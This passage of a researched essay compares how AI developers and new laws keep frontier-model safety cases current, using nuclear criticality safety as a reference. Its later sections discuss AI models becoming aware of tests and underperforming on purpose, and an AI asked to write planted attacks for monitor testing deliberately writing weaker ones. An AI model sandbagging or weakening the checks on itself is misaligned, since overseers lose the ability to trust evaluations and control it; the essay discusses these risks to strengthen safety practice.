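DeepMind uses this kind of early warning level, which it calls an alert threshold. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the document that accompanied Gemini 2.5 Pro explained that if a model stays below this threshold, DeepMind assumes that the models it develops before the next regular test will stay below the critical level. The assumption is reasonable only if the gap between the two levels is larger than the growth in capability between tests.

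Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress is too fast for the safety margin. This addresses the right problem, but "may" makes the response optional, and DeepMind gives no figure for the growth it assumes. DeepMind may also change an alert threshold after a model reaches it, provided it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. The company should record its reasons, because the change could be a sensible correction to a threshold set too low or a way to ignore a warning.

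Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats the rate of progress as a threshold in its own right. It says one sign that AI has begun to automate AI research is that progress doubles in speed and AI is plausibly a large part of the reason. In the policy's example, a combined measure of computing power and efficiency that normally grows ninefold in a year instead grows 81-fold. A fourfold increase would then take less than four months instead of nearly eight. Growth in this measure isn't the same as growth in dangerous abilities, but a company that saw such a change would have good reason to test more often.

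This arithmetic assumes smooth growth. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models get larger. No fixed testing interval protects against a sudden jump, so companies should also test whenever they finish training a new version. DeepMind does something similar by comparing new versions with the last one it fully assessed.

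### Who has to update, and how fast

Two sets of public rules now require AI developers to keep their safety documents current. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is binding on the largest developers. The table compares both texts, as first published, with three company frameworks, including the April 2025 version of OpenAI's.

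| Rule | Who acts, and who checks | How fast | Does use stop meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer; the EU's AI Office receives its reports | Before releasing a deliberate change that undermines the safety justification; otherwise within a reasonable time, and every six months for the most capable models | Not automatically, but the developer must act on unacceptable risk, if necessary by withdrawing the model |
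| California SB 53 | The developer; the state can impose fines | A report when it releases a new or substantially modified model; 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No general duty to stop |
| Anthropic | The company, with outside review of some risk reports | Through its risk reports | Depends partly on what competitors do |
| OpenAI | The company's leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Before releasing a new frontier model, or after a significant change in how it deploys one | New releases wait for safeguards above a set level of capability |
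| DeepMind | The company's internal governance bodies | Before the first outside release of a new model; for later versions, if a gain in capability could undermine the safety justification | New releases wait; no fixed rule for models already in use |

In every case the developer decides whether its own safety argument still holds. The EU code comes closest to the nuclear process for handling a potential inadequacy, because it requires an update when there are reasonable grounds for doubt. But it sets no fixed deadline for most updates and doesn't require developers to restrict the model while they investigate.

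The rules also differ over the browser in the register example. Under the EU code, giving a model access to additional tools can require an update, and OpenAI's framework covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys a model. DeepMind decides whether to reassess a model by comparing versions, and adding a browser doesn't create a new version. DeepMind tries to account for this by testing each model with the kinds of tools people are likely to add, which works if it guesses correctly. The billing company would have to handle the change itself, because all five sets of rules are for companies that develop models.

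SB 53 depends heavily on what companies promise. It requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, review it every year and follow it. If the framework doesn't commit the company to stop, the law doesn't either. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, so gaps in the frameworks can spread to the laws.

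More AI companies have written down how they will update their safety policies than when they will halt development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 policies that explain how the company will update the policy, nine that cover how often it will test its models, and eight that set conditions for halting development.

AI developers often change their safety policies. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and its August risk report describes new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions in two years. Frequent revision is probably a good sign in a young field, but a control that cites "the company's threshold" can lose its basis even if the model stays the same. A register should therefore name both the policy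 version and the model version.

Anthropic's promises have also become weaker in one respect. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* said that if a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". That commitment was close to a nuclear contractor's duty to put a facility in a safe condition. Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry and writes that it can't commit to following them alone, because if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

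GovAI's reviewers think, on balance, that it is better for a company to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments it won't follow. That is a fair defense of the wording, but it doesn't help anyone who uses a model during the weeks when its safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic has meanwhile strengthened outside scrutiny. The company says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, has been able to request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers.

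DeepMind has less outside scrutiny of this kind. Its 2026 framework adds a three-sentence section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the section thin and criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgment. It welcomes the new "tracked capability levels", which are set below the critical ones. One of these covers stealth and situational awareness, the two abilities that DeepMind argued Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have to a sufficient degree. Once a model reaches this level, DeepMind periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from high-risk uses inside the company. This is an improvement because DeepMind now has a plan for when its earlier argument no longer holds.

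Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The rules in the table mostly rely on developers' willingness. RobotCorp's approach suggests a less drastic requirement that regulators could consider, in which a model whose safety argument is in doubt keeps working but loses the permissions that depended on that argument.

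### The case against borrowing from nuclear safety

Criticality engineers can calculate k-effective, compare the calculation with experiments and weigh the uranium. AI developers have no quantity equivalent to k-effective. A score on a set of hacking exercises measures the danger only indirectly, and two reasonable teams could choose different exercises and reach different answers. Anthropic concedes in its 2026 policy that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

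Lee and colleagues add that a model's abilities emerge from training rather than from a specification. Its behavior also varies with its instructions and tools, so engineers can't assess the model on its own and assume it will behave the same way in a new product.

AI developers also deliberately increase the abilities they are supposed to limit, so safety arguments based on what a model can't do soon stop being valid. Barrett and colleagues expect that these arguments will probably no longer work for the most capable systems.

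The most serious difference is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on that report, Mowshowitz writes that the new model is much more aware of being tested and that the evidence on how much this affects the results is mixed. Anthropic's August report raises the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes. If so, testing a doubtful assumption, the usual remedy, may produce a reassuring but wrong answer.

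There is also the practical objection that a company updating its models every few weeks could spend more time on its register than on safety, and that a long, tidy table could make managers overconfident. The Nimrod safety case included a hazard list, but it did not prevent the loss of an aircraft.

### The case for it

Many assumptions about AI systems are easy to check. Trying to reach an outside address could have revealed on the first day that Anthropic's "isolated" test environments were online. Checking this doesn't require a theory of how the model thinks, and neither does checking which permissions an agent has, which version is running, or whether reviewers are reading what they approve.

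Nuclear safety is also less exact than the comparison suggests. Engineers at Columbia understood fission very well but were wrong about chemistry, airflow and what people would do. Deciding whether a change is "unlikely" enough for double contingency usually takes judgment. Lee and colleagues accept that traditional safety cases already deal with probability, human operators and gradual drift. They think AI differs mainly in where the uncertainty lies and how late it appears, often after the system is in use. The practice of recording assumptions still applies, but these differences are a reason to check them more often.

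Developers keep raising the capability of AI systems. Analysts can partly account for this by treating growth as an assumption with a measured rate and a margin, as in the interval example. This works less well if abilities appear suddenly.

For models that respond to tests, the best approach is to rely on controls that don't use the test results. In the RobotCorp case, the checks on code examine what the agent wrote, so they don't depend on how capable it appeared in an evaluation. Barrett and colleagues therefore leave deliberate underperformance out of that part of the argument. They don't discuss a limit of this approach. RobotCorp has to measure its checks with planted attacks as good as any the agent could write. If no human can write attacks that good, the testers may have to ask an AI for them, and that AI might deliberately write weaker ones.

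An AI that helps assess itself raises a similar problem. Anthropic's August report has a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". The RobotCorp team decided that anything the agent writes while coding, including its own tests, should count as evidence only if someone has confirmed it independently. They also worry that if the agent helps build the tools that check its code, the tools will miss the same errors the agent does. A model's review of its own risk assessment could be useful for finding mistakes, but the model's approval should not count as evidence.

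The objection about paperwork is strongest against a register meant to include every assumption. Nuclear engineers faced the same problem with infraction traps and responded by controlling only the assumptions that the calculation depends on. An AI company could similarly start with the few assumptions whose failure would disable more than one control.

Some developers have started to record such assumptions. DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a section on the key assumptions in its assessment of whether people could lose control of the model. A list like this is much more useful when each assumption has an owner, a check and an action, because someone then has to act if the assumption fails.

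The precision of nuclear safety limits does not transfer to AI. An engineer can justify a limit of 350 grams of uranium in a glovebox with a calculation and a known critical mass. RobotCorp's figure of 1 in 10,000 has no such support, and splitting it into fractions of 1 in 40,000 makes it look more exact than it is. AI companies would do better to set limits on things they can measure, such as permissions and the share of planted faults that reviewers catch. If a company can't check whether its model behaves the same way in tests and in real work, it shouldn't give the model any permission that is safe only if the behavior is the same.
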